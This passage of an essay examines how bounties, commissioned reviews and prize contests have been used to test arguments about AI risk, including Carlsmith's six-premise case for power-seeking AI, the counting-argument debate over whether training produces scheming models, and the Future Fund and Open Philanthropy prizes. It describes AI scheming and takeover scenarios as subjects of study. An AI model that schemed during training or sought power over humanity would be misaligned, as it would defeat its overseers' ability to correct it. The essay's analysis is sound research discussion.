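The bounty can look like a bargain because the AI Futures Project paid $1,000, split equally between titotal and Johnson, and learned of errors that accounted for most of a 27-month shift in one of its models. ERROR might pay several times as much for a review of one psychology paper. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had attacked the Red Teaming contest, praised the exchange in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thought the way to get criticism this careful was to publish a wrong answer at length, then listen and make the model less wrong.

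But titotal probably didn't do the work for the money. He wrote in his spare time because he thought people were basing life decisions on a bad model. If the critique took him 100 hours, he earned $5 an hour. The authors' openness may have mattered more than the reward. Lifland answered titotal's questions and checked his draft, and titotal credited the authors with being helpful.

The money can also seem to reward the correctable part of a critique without addressing the main dispute. The listed reasons for the award were the misleading graph, the mistaken argument and the inconsistent forecasts. titotal received nothing specifically for his case against the curve, or for his claim that nobody should rely on such a model. He got five times the advertised rate for a single error, but the authors described the extra as appreciation for his work and did not concede the larger points.

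That account of the payments is accurate, but it is a weak criticism of the authors. They could not have verified the objection to the curve in June 2025, and paying for it would have meant paying for a claim they believed was false. They also answered it at length and relied less on the curve a year later, so the objection may have influenced them even though they didn't pay for it.

Publishing every submission, including the rejected ones, would help outsiders judge whether the project treated critics fairly, as curl's published reports do. The project could also make its $250 offer easier to check by recording each author's forecasts before and after they read a critique. This would show whether an author had changed their mind, but not whether they had a good reason.

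## One argument for AI risk, with its logic and its premises checked separately

Critics of AI 2027 could run its code and find a bug. But people who argue that AI could take control away from humanity usually do so in ordinary prose, which makes it hard for a critic to say which step is wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect advanced AI to kill everyone, for neither laying out their premises clearly nor offering a theory that data could refute.

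Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while working for Open Philanthropy. He set out his premises one by one and gave each a probability. Because he separated the steps, a critic can check his reasoning without deciding whether the premises are true.

### The six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people.

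| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek unintended power than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of those in use will seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
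| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it highly unstable. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

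In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note has no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had revised. Raising the third premise from 40% to 80% would have been enough, and so would raising each of the first five by 6 to 12 percentage points.

### Checking the logic

Anyone can confirm the multiplication. Multiplying is also the right thing to do, because each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. For any two claims A and B,

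P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A is true).

The rule works even if the claims aren't independent, as long as the second probability is conditional on the first claim. Suppose A has a 50% chance of being true, and B has a 90% chance if A is true and a 10% chance if A is false. B's overall chance is then 50%. Multiplying the two overall chances gives 25%, but the chance that both are true is 45%. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates Carlsmith's premises as unconditional claims. Anyone who assigned probabilities to those claims and multiplied them would risk this mistake.

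The conclusion also follows from the premises, because if all six are true, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. But the catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false, for instance if somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity when there is no strong incentive to. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith said so, and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

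Carlsmith's estimates contain a small inconsistency that a careful reader could have reported. In an appendix, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.55%. The original six premises multiply to 5.14%. Whenever all six are true, the three are true as well, so the short version can't be less probable than the long one. Changing the 20% to 23% fixes this. Both totals round to 5%, and Carlsmith had warned that small differences were noise. A reader who reported the error would deserve a bounty, even though the correction would not change anyone's mind about AI.

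### Twelve reviews

Open Philanthropy asked people outside the project to review a draft. Carlsmith published ten of their reviews in December 2021, with his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He later added two more. Ten of the twelve reviewers gave their names: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Nate Soares, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. The other two were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

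Reviewers filled in a form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which asked for objections and for a probability on each premise. They sent it to Open Philanthropy, which planned to share the answers with Carlsmith, but reviewers could send private comments separately. The instructions contain no mention of a fee, or of any reward for finding a fault or for agreeing with the report.

The reviewers' totals ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). The median was a little under 3%, and seven of the twelve gave a lower figure than Carlsmith. Open Philanthropy later paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, whose combined estimate was 1%.

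### Does splitting the argument lower the total?

Soares and Kokotajlo both worried that the six-step layout makes the risk look smaller than it is. People hesitate to write down very high probabilities, and each extra step adds another number they may understate. Suppose someone is 99% sure of every step but never writes more than 90%. Over six steps, their actual beliefs multiply to 94%, but the numbers they write multiply to 53%. Over twelve steps, the figures are 89% and 28%.

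The arithmetic shows that such a bias is possible, but it is harder to establish whether it affected anyone here. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%. He gave an overall probability of 65%, but that estimate may have included routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the overall probability they gave directly, although the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products.

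Carlsmith knew that splitting an argument into many premises can make the final estimate too low, and he wrote the three-premise version partly to test for this. He got almost the same overall probability, but the test was weak because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also pointed out that using few premises can bias people the other way, by hiding how many things have to happen for one of them to be true. A payer could measure the effect fairly cheaply by randomly assigning forecasters to the short version or the long one.

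Such a test would miss a further objection from Soares, which is that Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong, when someone could equally list what has to go right. If survival depends on six things, each 80% likely given the others before it, the chance of survival is only 26%. Carlsmith's appendix includes a version that ends in survival, but it reverses each of his premises instead of starting from a separate list. Lifland made a similar point using board games, where good players often look for positions from which they can expect to win. He thought readers who asked how the world could reach a safe and stable position would find it harder than they expected, because any new developer could upset that position. Someone with perfectly consistent beliefs would get the same answer from either list, but real people probably wouldn't, and they can't tell by logic alone which list to trust.

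### Locating a disagreement

Aschenbrenner and Lifland both reached their totals by multiplying, so the gap between them can be divided exactly among the premises.

| Premise | Aschenbrenner | Lifland | Lifland's figure divided by Aschenbrenner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 25% | 65% | 2.6 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 75% | 1.9 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 1.4 |
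| 5. Humanity loses power | 20% | 80% | 4.0 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| Total | 0.5% | 30% | 58 |

Aschenbrenner and Lifland disagreed most about the fifth premise. But if Aschenbrenner had adopted Lifland's figure for it and kept his own for the rest, his total would have risen only to about 2%. They disagreed to some extent about everything, so no single argument would have resolved their disagreement.

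Aschenbrenner (2021), in his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, expected that people could stop a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its makers want. He thought many other advanced AIs would exist by then and keep it in check, much as countries and companies restrain one another today. People could also cut off its supply of computer chips, if necessary by sending the US Navy to intercept shipments.

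Carlsmith answered that he wasn't worried only about one AI taking over. No single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them, because humans as a whole are so much more capable. In the same way, people could lose ground to many AIs that were competing with each other. Humans might stay competitive by building powerful AIs that were safe, but under the third premise this will be hard. Otherwise they would have to rely on other advantages, such as good computer security or control of chips, which Carlsmith expected to help only for a while. He thought he and Aschenbrenner differed mainly on how much such advantages would help.

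That exchange turned a vague disagreement about whether AI would get out of control into a fairly specific one, but did not settle it, because nobody in 2021 could observe a contest between people and such systems. The disagreement over the sixth premise is even harder to settle. Aschenbrenner gave it 50% partly because the AIs' values might be better than those of humans, and whether they would be is a question of ethics as much as of fact.

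Estimates varied most on whether alignment, the task of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend, would be hard. Thorstad gave this premise, the third, a probability of 0.1%, Garfinkel 15%, and Carlsmith 40%. Soares gave 95% to a similar premise that didn't assume strong incentives. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek unintended power, but he was much less sure about a system that only had to behave in the circumstances it would actually meet. He was also unsure how many unsafe systems would pass their tests and look worth using. The premise compares the difficulty of building two kinds of machine, and nobody had built either when the reviewers gave their probabilities.

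Some of the premises could be checked later. The first has a date, and the fourth has a threshold of $1 trillion in damage, about six times that done by Hurricane Katrina, though somebody would still have to decide whether the damage came from a flaw in the systems' aims or from human misuse. The fifth premise would need better resolution criteria, because two people who bet on it could still disagree in 2070 about who had won. Garfinkel, in his answers to the form, was unsure what would count as humanity permanently losing power. He asked about the world of Robin Hanson's book *Age of Em*, in which computer copies of human minds come to dominate. Carlsmith replied that it depended on whether the copies were human and on how far people had chosen the change.

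### Paying for a review whatever it concludes

A funder that commissions reviews pays each critic a fixed fee to read the work and report on it, even if the critic finds nothing. The funder therefore doesn't need to know which objections are right, which is the main difficulty with a bounty for an unverifiable premise. It also knows the total cost in advance. At a hypothetical fee of $2,000 each, twelve reviews would cost $24,000, slightly more than Jennifer Lin won for her one review of Cotra's AI forecast.

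A flat fee also gives reviewers no reason to exaggerate, but a careless review earns as much as a thorough one. ERROR addresses this with a bonus for serious mistakes, but somebody has to judge how serious they are, and nobody could do that reliably for an objection to Carlsmith's third premise. A funder can instead publish the reviews, so that careless reviewers risk their reputations.

The greater weakness is that the payer picks the reviewers. Here the payer was also the author's employer, and it chose two people, Garfinkel and Soares, who already knew the work.

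Carlsmith's report thanks both of them for help at earlier stages. Garfinkel wrote that it would have changed his views more if he had not already met many of its points in drafts and conversations. Paying people who have already helped with a report brings fewer new objections.

The panel's median depended on whom Open Philanthropy chose, even though it didn't choose only people who agreed with Carlsmith. Three more reviewers as worried as Soares would have raised the median from just under 3% to 9%, and three more who agreed with Aschenbrenner would have lowered it to 2%. The median is therefore weak evidence of what experts in general believed. The written objections are more useful, because a reader can weigh them without knowing how the funder chose the reviewers. A funder could reduce its influence by letting known critics of the work nominate half the panel.

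Carlsmith didn't move towards the panel's average either. Seven of the first ten published reviewers had given lower overall estimates than his, and five months later he announced that his own had gone up. He may have had good reasons, since the number of lower estimates doesn't by itself show that his was too high.

### A logical flaw that became a dispute about premises

An invalid inference is a flaw that can be checked, so a critic who finds one in an argument for AI risk should be able to collect a bounty. In February 2024, Belrose and Pope claimed in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* to have found one in Carlsmith's later report on scheming. An AI is scheming if it behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals afterwards.

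They attacked the following argument. An AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to behave well in training, because this would help it survive and pursue the goal later. An AI that behaves well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

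Belrose and Pope answered with a parody of the argument, using a neural network that researchers had trained on 992 addition problems, out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers with up to four digits. The number of rules that fit all 992 examples is about 430 million digits long, and almost all of those rules get new sums wrong. By the same reasoning, the network should have failed on nearly every new problem, but it learned to add. Networks can still learn bad rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that answered almost every training example correctly but did no better than chance on new ones.

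A formula shows what is missing from the counting argument. Let N be the number of possible schemers and M the number of possible non-schemers, and let a and b be the average chances that training produces any particular one of each. The probability of getting a schemer is

Na / (Na + Mb).

If there are 1,000 possible schemers for every non-schemer and training is equally likely to produce any of them, the probability of getting a schemer is 99.9%. If training is 10,000 times as likely to produce a particular non-schemer as a particular schemer, the probability is 9%. The count is the same in both cases, so we can't work out the probability from it without knowing something about how training works.

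Carlsmith welcomed the criticism. He had already told Belrose and Pope that he put more weight on a looser version of the argument, which he called "hazy". In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so people should take the possibility seriously unless they have a particular reason to rule it out. One commenter agreed that the strict version was very weak, and thought the hazy one was better but still weak evidence. Another objected to the parody, arguing that engineers can avoid bad rules in ordinary machine learning because they spent years developing methods for it, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming.

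The later post *Counting arguments in AI safety* includes this qualification in its definition: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Under this definition the argument is valid, and the two sides disagree about whether a strong reason exists. Belrose and Pope believed one did, because networks tend to learn rules whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape.

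Their case also depends on what a goal is. They argued that counting possible goals makes sense only if an AI has a separate internal goal that controls everything it does. In their view, people describe an AI as having a goal when its behaviour fits a pattern, so an AI that behaves well has good goals in every sense that matters. Philosophers have debated this question about human and animal minds for decades.

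### Could anyone have awarded the bounty?

A neutral checker could have paid Belrose and Pope for showing that the number of possible schemers does not by itself make scheming likely. The example with the two probabilities proves this in a way both sides could accept. Carlsmith might still have disputed the award, because he had written "other things equal" and could reply that he had never claimed more.

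The checker could not have paid them for the claim in their title, that counting arguments provide no evidence at all. Checking it would have meant judging how much weight the hazy version deserves, which was the point in dispute. AI 2027 made a similar distinction when it paid titotal for pointing out a misleading graph but not for his case against its growth curve.

The award also would not have shown how much the risk estimate should change. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith described several ways people might use unsafe systems without being deceived by them, for example because the systems were profitable and their owners overestimated their control over them. If losing the counting argument had lowered the probability of his third premise from 40% to 30%, his original total would have fallen from 5.1% to 3.9%, but the total would hardly have changed if he had based that premise mainly on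 the other routes.

### What an experiment could settle

Thorstad is still disputing the premises five years after his review. He accepts that power would help an AI achieve many different goals, but says it doesn't follow that the AI would pursue power, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI could also be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it valued green tea slightly too much.

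Experiments have confirmed part of the opposing case. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible and destroyed a whole forest. Anyone with the code can check that systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. Thorstad replies that these agents were very simple, and that no known example comes close to a failure that would lead an AI to disempower humanity.

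Thorstad also informally tested GPT-4o, a model he described as far from the best, by asking whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Readers can easily repeat this test, but it is weak evidence about the premise, because a model can describe the right action and still do something else when working towards a goal. He acknowledges that a system that aimed to disempower humanity would have no reason to reveal its plans.

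A payer could make the test harder by choosing a training method, setting up tasks that would reward hidden misbehaviour, and deciding beforehand what result would count as scheming. Independent teams could then run the experiment, with a bounty for the first to produce that result without training the model to deceive. The payer could first ask reviewers how each possible result would change their probabilities, to find out whether the answer would matter. Aschenbrenner volunteered something close to this in 2021, when he wanted research into whether many AIs were likely to deceive people in the same way at the same time and said the findings could substantially change his estimate.

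## Prizes for changing a funder's mind about AI

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which was also paying for the Red Teaming contest, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its opinions about AI. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, asked Carlsmith's reviewers only for their opinions.

The Future Fund's staff expected a few difficult guesses about AI to guide hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) wrote that outsiders had not examined those guesses enough. The staff thought it quite possible that their concern with AI was "a misguided sideshow", that they should worry even more, or that they were working on the wrong parts of the problem.

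### The Future Fund's thresholds

The guesses concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the fund defined as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that changed the world as much as such AI would. The fund gave a probability for each of three claims and promised $500,000 for a published analysis that moved one of those probabilities to a stated threshold.

| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
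|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no such prize |

The probabilities were Nick Beckstead's own, and he described them as fair betting odds. To see how much evidence an entrant needed, convert a probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). Then

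new odds = old odds × L,

where L is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, and 10% means odds of 0.11. To win $500,000 by lowering the chance of AGI by 2043, an entrant therefore needed evidence 2.25 times as likely if AGI comes later as if it comes by then. Raising the chance to 45% took evidence about 3.3 times as likely if AGI comes by 2043, and raising it to 75% took a factor of 12. But nobody except Beckstead could say what L an essay had for him.

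Some prizes did not depend on a threshold. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on one of the questions, and the same for the standard critique of its position. It also promised $50,000 each to the three entries that most informed its thinking and $15,000 each to at least three more, so it was committed to paying at least $195,000 even if none of its probabilities changed. Carlsmith's report was among the earlier works that would have qualified for $200,000. Beckstead had found the reviews of that report helpful to varying degrees, but wrote that none would have won a large prize.

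The fund's staff would judge the entries. Their decisions would be final, and they would not explain them to the losers. They accepted that critics might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake, so they added a second panel of superforecasters, chosen by the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc., to read some of the entries that had attracted votes or nominations. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had not awarded it one, the fund would pay $200,000 or more, to at most one entrant for each claim. The panel could also recommend extra awards of the smaller prizes. The organisers admitted that superforecasters had shown their skill only on shorter-term questions, and called them a lay jury.

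This limited the fund's power to deny that it had changed its mind, but didn't remove the temptation to deny it. By refusing a $1.5 million prize, the fund could still save up to $1.3 million even if the superforecasters overruled it.

### What entrants would have done for the money

Readers pointed out other problems in the comments under Beckstead's announcement, including that thresholds could divide the money unfairly. Suppose two essays each contain evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if AGI comes after 2043 as if it comes earlier. The essay that Beckstead reads first lowers his probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 14.3%. The second lowers it to 10% and triggers the prize, although both contributed equally. The fund said that it might, at its discretion, split the credit or pay for intermediate changes.

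An entrant could also gain by leaving out evidence. Suppose a researcher has found one piece of evidence that divides the odds of AGI by 2043 by 2.5 and another that multiplies them by 2.5. An essay with both would leave Beckstead at 20%, while an essay with only the first would take him to 9% and earn the researcher $500,000. A judge who understands this will distrust one-sided essays, but can't tell how much an author has left out. One reader suggested paying in proportion to the change in probability. That would solve the problem of the two essays, but the researcher would still earn more by leaving out the second piece of evidence.

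Several readers did not know which claims to argue against. One had started an essay on why the risk was high, but couldn't tell which of Beckstead's beliefs made his estimate lower. The reply was to look at Carlsmith's premises and give reasons to change their probabilities. Another reader quoted expert reviews, several of them hostile, of the reports the fund relied on, and asked why the reviews had changed so little. (Others thought the quotations made the reviews sound harsher than they were.) Experts who found the whole subject silly would want that question answered before they put in weeks of work.

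Entries might also go unread, because the staff planned to rely partly on people they trusted to tell them which ones deserved attention. A reader noted that half the winning entries in a recent Open Philanthropy contest had received almost no votes or comments, and that Open Philanthropy found them only because it had promised to read everything.

The fund had called the prizes a "bold and decisive" test of whether large rewards could bring out valuable criticism, but nobody learned whether they would have worked. FTX went bankrupt in November, the month before entries were due, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a personal note to the announcement saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid, and advised entrants to save their work for a contest at Open Philanthropy.

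### From thresholds to a ranking

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, pre-announced a replacement for the Future Fund's prize on 21 November 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) page. The new contest kept two of the Future Fund's questions, one on AGI by 2043 and one on catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 in six prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. They accepted anything published since the day the Future Fund announced its prize, so that entrants left without a contest could compete.

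The largest change was that Open Philanthropy set no thresholds and instead asked how far an essay would "substantively inform" a panel of its employees. An essay could change a panellist's best estimate or how they spread probability over possible dates or outcomes. It could also clarify a concept or identify a crux (a question whose answer would change somebody's mind) without changing any probability. Judges gave changed beliefs 67% of the weight and clearer concepts 33%.

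Open Philanthropy kept the panel anonymous so that entrants would not tailor their work to one judge's beliefs, but it published the range of the panellists' estimates. They put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and about 45%, and the chance of catastrophe between about 5% and 50%. The two AGI figures are the same ones at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000, so the panellists already disagreed with each other by more than the fund had wanted an entrant to shift Beckstead.

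When the total prize money is fixed, the funder has no financial reason to deny that it changed its mind. The Future Fund would have saved money by staying unconvinced, whereas Open Philanthropy owed $225,000 whatever its judges came to believe. But fixed awards reveal less about whether anyone was persuaded. If the Future Fund had paid a threshold prize, the public would have learned that Beckstead's probability had passed a known level. The top essay in a ranking wins $50,000 even if it hardly changed anyone's mind.

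Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions. Only one of the six winners mainly addressed when AGI would arrive. This disappointed Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay on that question and had expected three of the winners to address it.

### An argument from interest rates

The winner on timelines was *AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, which shared first prize. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information. The essay starts from a standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

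r = ρ + σg.

Here ρ is how strongly people prefer money now to money later, partly because they may die first. Expected growth is g, and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending even over time. People who expect to be far richer soon, or to die soon, have little reason to save, so they lend less and interest rates rise. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the real rate rises from 3% to 31% if expected growth jumps from 2% a year to 30%. Investors who expected transformative AI soon should therefore push rates up, whether they thought it would make people richer or kill them.

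Yet the real rate on 30-year US government debt was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and his co-authors put the Future Fund's figures into a spreadsheet they had built to allow for uncertainty. In the spreadsheet, a 45% chance of AGI by 2043 raised the 30-year real rate by about 3 percentage points, a 20% chance by 1.1, and a 10% chance by 0.5. An even chance of AGI by 2027 raised it by 13 points. They concluded that either AGI is probably not close, or markets are badly wrong and investors could make around $1 trillion by betting on higher rates.

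Much of this is easy to check, because bond yields are public and anyone can change the numbers in the spreadsheet. With the chance of AGI set to zero, the model gives a real rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 points above the actual one. The authors acknowledged the gap, attributed it to the model's simplicity, and relied on the differences between its results. But the gap is larger than the 1.1-point difference between the model's rates for Beckstead's 20% chance of AGI and for no chance. The model is some evidence that investors didn't expect AGI within ten years, but it is little help in determining whether they agreed with Beckstead or had never thought about the subject.

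The historical evidence takes more judgement to assess. The authors plotted real interest rates against later growth in four countries and found that the two tended to rise together, but warned that the observations overlapped and that they had run no formal tests. Chow and colleagues reworked the essay that November as an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

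No calculation can show that investors are good at pricing something that has never happened. An investor who expects AGI soon may not bother to bet on it, because by the time the profit arrives, everyone might be dead or so rich that it doesn't matter. Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal when the essay came out and was confused that the judges rated the essay so highly. Sanders thought "refuted" was too strong, since people with a lot of money at stake had reasons to be right. Another reader said that anybody could see, without looking at interest rates, that investors were ignoring AGI.

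Matthew Barnett, a researcher who had also entered the contest, doubted the premise that AGI would raise interest rates. News of AGI might make people keener to invest, for example for fear of missing out on enormous wealth, and more money to lend would push rates down. Low rates would then be poor evidence of what investors expected.

Economists were still arguing about that premise in 2026. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models. Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around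 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

If those releases made investors expect faster growth or greater danger, the simple formula predicts the opposite. Andrews and Farboodi list several explanations. Investors may have come to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. AI may be enriching people who save most of their money, or making US government debt look safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. The judges had none of this evidence in 2023, and a payer who had waited for the premise to be confirmed would not have paid yet.

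### An argument from evolution

Quintin Pope, who later joined Belrose in attacking counting arguments, won the other first prize for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). People who expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI's abilities, often point to human history. Evolution slowly produced a brain that could learn much faster than evolution itself, and people then built a civilisation very quickly by evolution's standards. They argue that training might likewise produce an AI with a faster learning process inside it, and that the AI's abilities would then grow much faster than its makers were improving them.

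Pope argued that culture caused the human leap. When an animal dies, almost everything it learned is lost, and only small changes in the balance of inherited traits carry over. Humans escaped this loss by passing on what they learned through culture. In Pope's view, AI training has no comparable loss to escape, because every step builds directly on the steps before it.

A toy model shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose each generation discovers d useful skills and hands on a share k of everything it knows. The number of skills then settles at

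d / (1 − k).

If nothing carries over, each generation has only the d skills it discovered. Without any improvement in the brain, the total grows to 10d if 90% carries over, and to 100d if 99% does.

A biologist can check part of Pope's case. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply prompted by the prize, argues that his account is misleading about evolutionary history. Many animals learn from their parents and from one another, so k was above zero before humans existed. This correction doesn't necessarily defeat Pope's argument, since raising k from 50% to 99% would still multiply the number of skills by 50.

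It is less clear whether AI has already escaped the same kind of loss. A chatbot that works out how to solve a problem in one conversation usually doesn't retain the method for the next, so a critic could say that k is still low for what AI systems learn in use. If developers found a way for thousands of copies to keep and share such lessons, abilities might jump after all. Pope's title is also stronger than his reasoning supports, as was the title about counting arguments. Explaining one leap shows that it is a poor guide to AI training, but we might still learn something from evolution about other leaps.

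### "How has Open Philanthropy updated?"

In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, published in September 2023, Schukraft (2023) cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. They sometimes liked an essay because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. He could also easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners.

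The top comment under the announcement asked how Open Philanthropy's views had changed, and by how much. Schukraft answered that the organisation had no single view on such questions, and that even for the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". They had asked for the best challenges to their worldview, so he was not surprised that the winners were less worried about AI than they were. Another reader, Shay Ben Moshe, listed the ways the rules said an essay could inform a panellist, and asked whether any essay had done so, and how. Mowshowitz wanted to know which points the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. Without that information, he expected most of the work by entrants and judges to go to waste.

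Open Philanthropy could have answered much of this cheaply. It only had to ask its panellists for their probabilities again.

The missing explanations mattered most where an essay seemed to contain a mistake. Alex Bates, who had won the largest prize in the Red Teaming contest, received $25,000 for an essay that split AI risk into stages and combined many people's estimates for each. Jaime Sevilla, commenting on the results, objected that the essay treated the estimates at different stages as independent, although a person who is worried about one stage tends to be worried about the next. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% at each of two stages and another gives 10% at each. Their own estimates of the overall risk are 81% and 1%, which average 41%, but pairing every answer at the first stage with every answer at the second gives an average of 25%. A small bounty for errors could have paid for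 Sevilla's point. Without an explanation, readers couldn't tell whether the judges had missed the problem or had valued the essay for something else.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risks of extinction and other catastrophes. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview. The award was 50% larger than a first prize, but the tournament had finished in October 2022, before the contest opened, so the contest did not produce the challenge that the funder judged best. The award was also small compared with the $6.3 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended for the institute's later research.

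### Whose mind should count

David Thorstad, who had given Carlsmith's argument the lowest probability of any reviewer, asked Open Philanthropy to appoint outside judges. He wrote that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally put at most one or two of its own people on the panel. Without outsiders, a group of people who already agree is likely to reinforce its own views.

Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink. He admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point from somebody with a very different worldview, because they would be less familiar with that person's way of arguing. The entrant would then win nothing despite being right. He and his colleagues had considered using outside judges but decided against it, because they wanted to update their own thinking and an outsider would find it harder to represent their point of view.

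Another commenter, Larks, gave the best defence of this choice. If an outside judge rewards an argument that doesn't convince Open Philanthropy, then Open Philanthropy has paid for nothing it can use. Where its grants go depends on its beliefs, so changing those beliefs is the right thing to pay for. As with GiveWell's contest, a tiny improvement in the grants would cover the cost, since a 0.17% gain on $300 million is enough to pay for a $500,000 prize.

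Thorstad replied that arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling may not be the ones that are compelling, and a persuasive mistake can make grants worse by just as much. Let t be the share of mind-changing arguments that are sound, G the gain from accepting a sound one, H the harm from accepting an unsound one, and R the reward. Paying for changes of mind is worthwhile only if

tG − (1 − t)H > R.

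If G and H are both $2 million and R is $500,000, more than 62.5% of the arguments that change the funder's mind must be sound. Large rewards might lower the share of sound arguments by attracting skilled persuaders.

The defence also assumes that the judges control the money. In a later discussion about hiring, Schukraft repeated that Open Philanthropy had no house view on AI timelines or the chance of doom. Different people there could reach different conclusions from the same essay, and outsiders couldn't tell how much influence the anonymous panellists had over grants.

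Thorstad and Larks could both have had much of what they wanted. The funder can decide which arguments would affect its grants, and people who don't share its views can then check those arguments for mistakes before any prize is paid. The Future Fund's superforecasters had only part of this role, because they could add a winner but not block one. A funder could also reserve some of the prize money for rebuttals to the finalists. Mowshowitz said it had never occurred to him to enter his reply to the interest-rate essay, and the reply to Pope appeared only after Pope had won.

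### Narrower offers since 2023

In 2025, AI 2027 offered $250 for changing its authors' minds, which is the same test the Future Fund's prize used. Because the sum is so small, they have less to gain than the Future Fund did by denying a change of mind, and their public updates at least let a critic see whether their forecasts moved.

A 2026 contest on a different subject gives entrants a more precise target. PhilEvents' *CFP* announces the Cluelessness Critiques Competition, run by the Effective Altruism Forum with an August deadline. Entrants critique one argument by Anthony DiGiovanni, who holds that our evidence about the distant effects of our actions is too coarse to show which action does more good. They must take one of three set approaches, such as challenging a specific premise. People who wanted to write for Beckstead had asked for that kind of guidance, but somebody still has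 to judge whether a challenge to a premise succeeds.

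## Public bets on AI milestones

The judges of Open Philanthropy's contest had to rank arguments about AI long before anyone could know which were right. People who disagree about the future of AI can avoid relying on such judgments by betting on what will happen and checking the result later.

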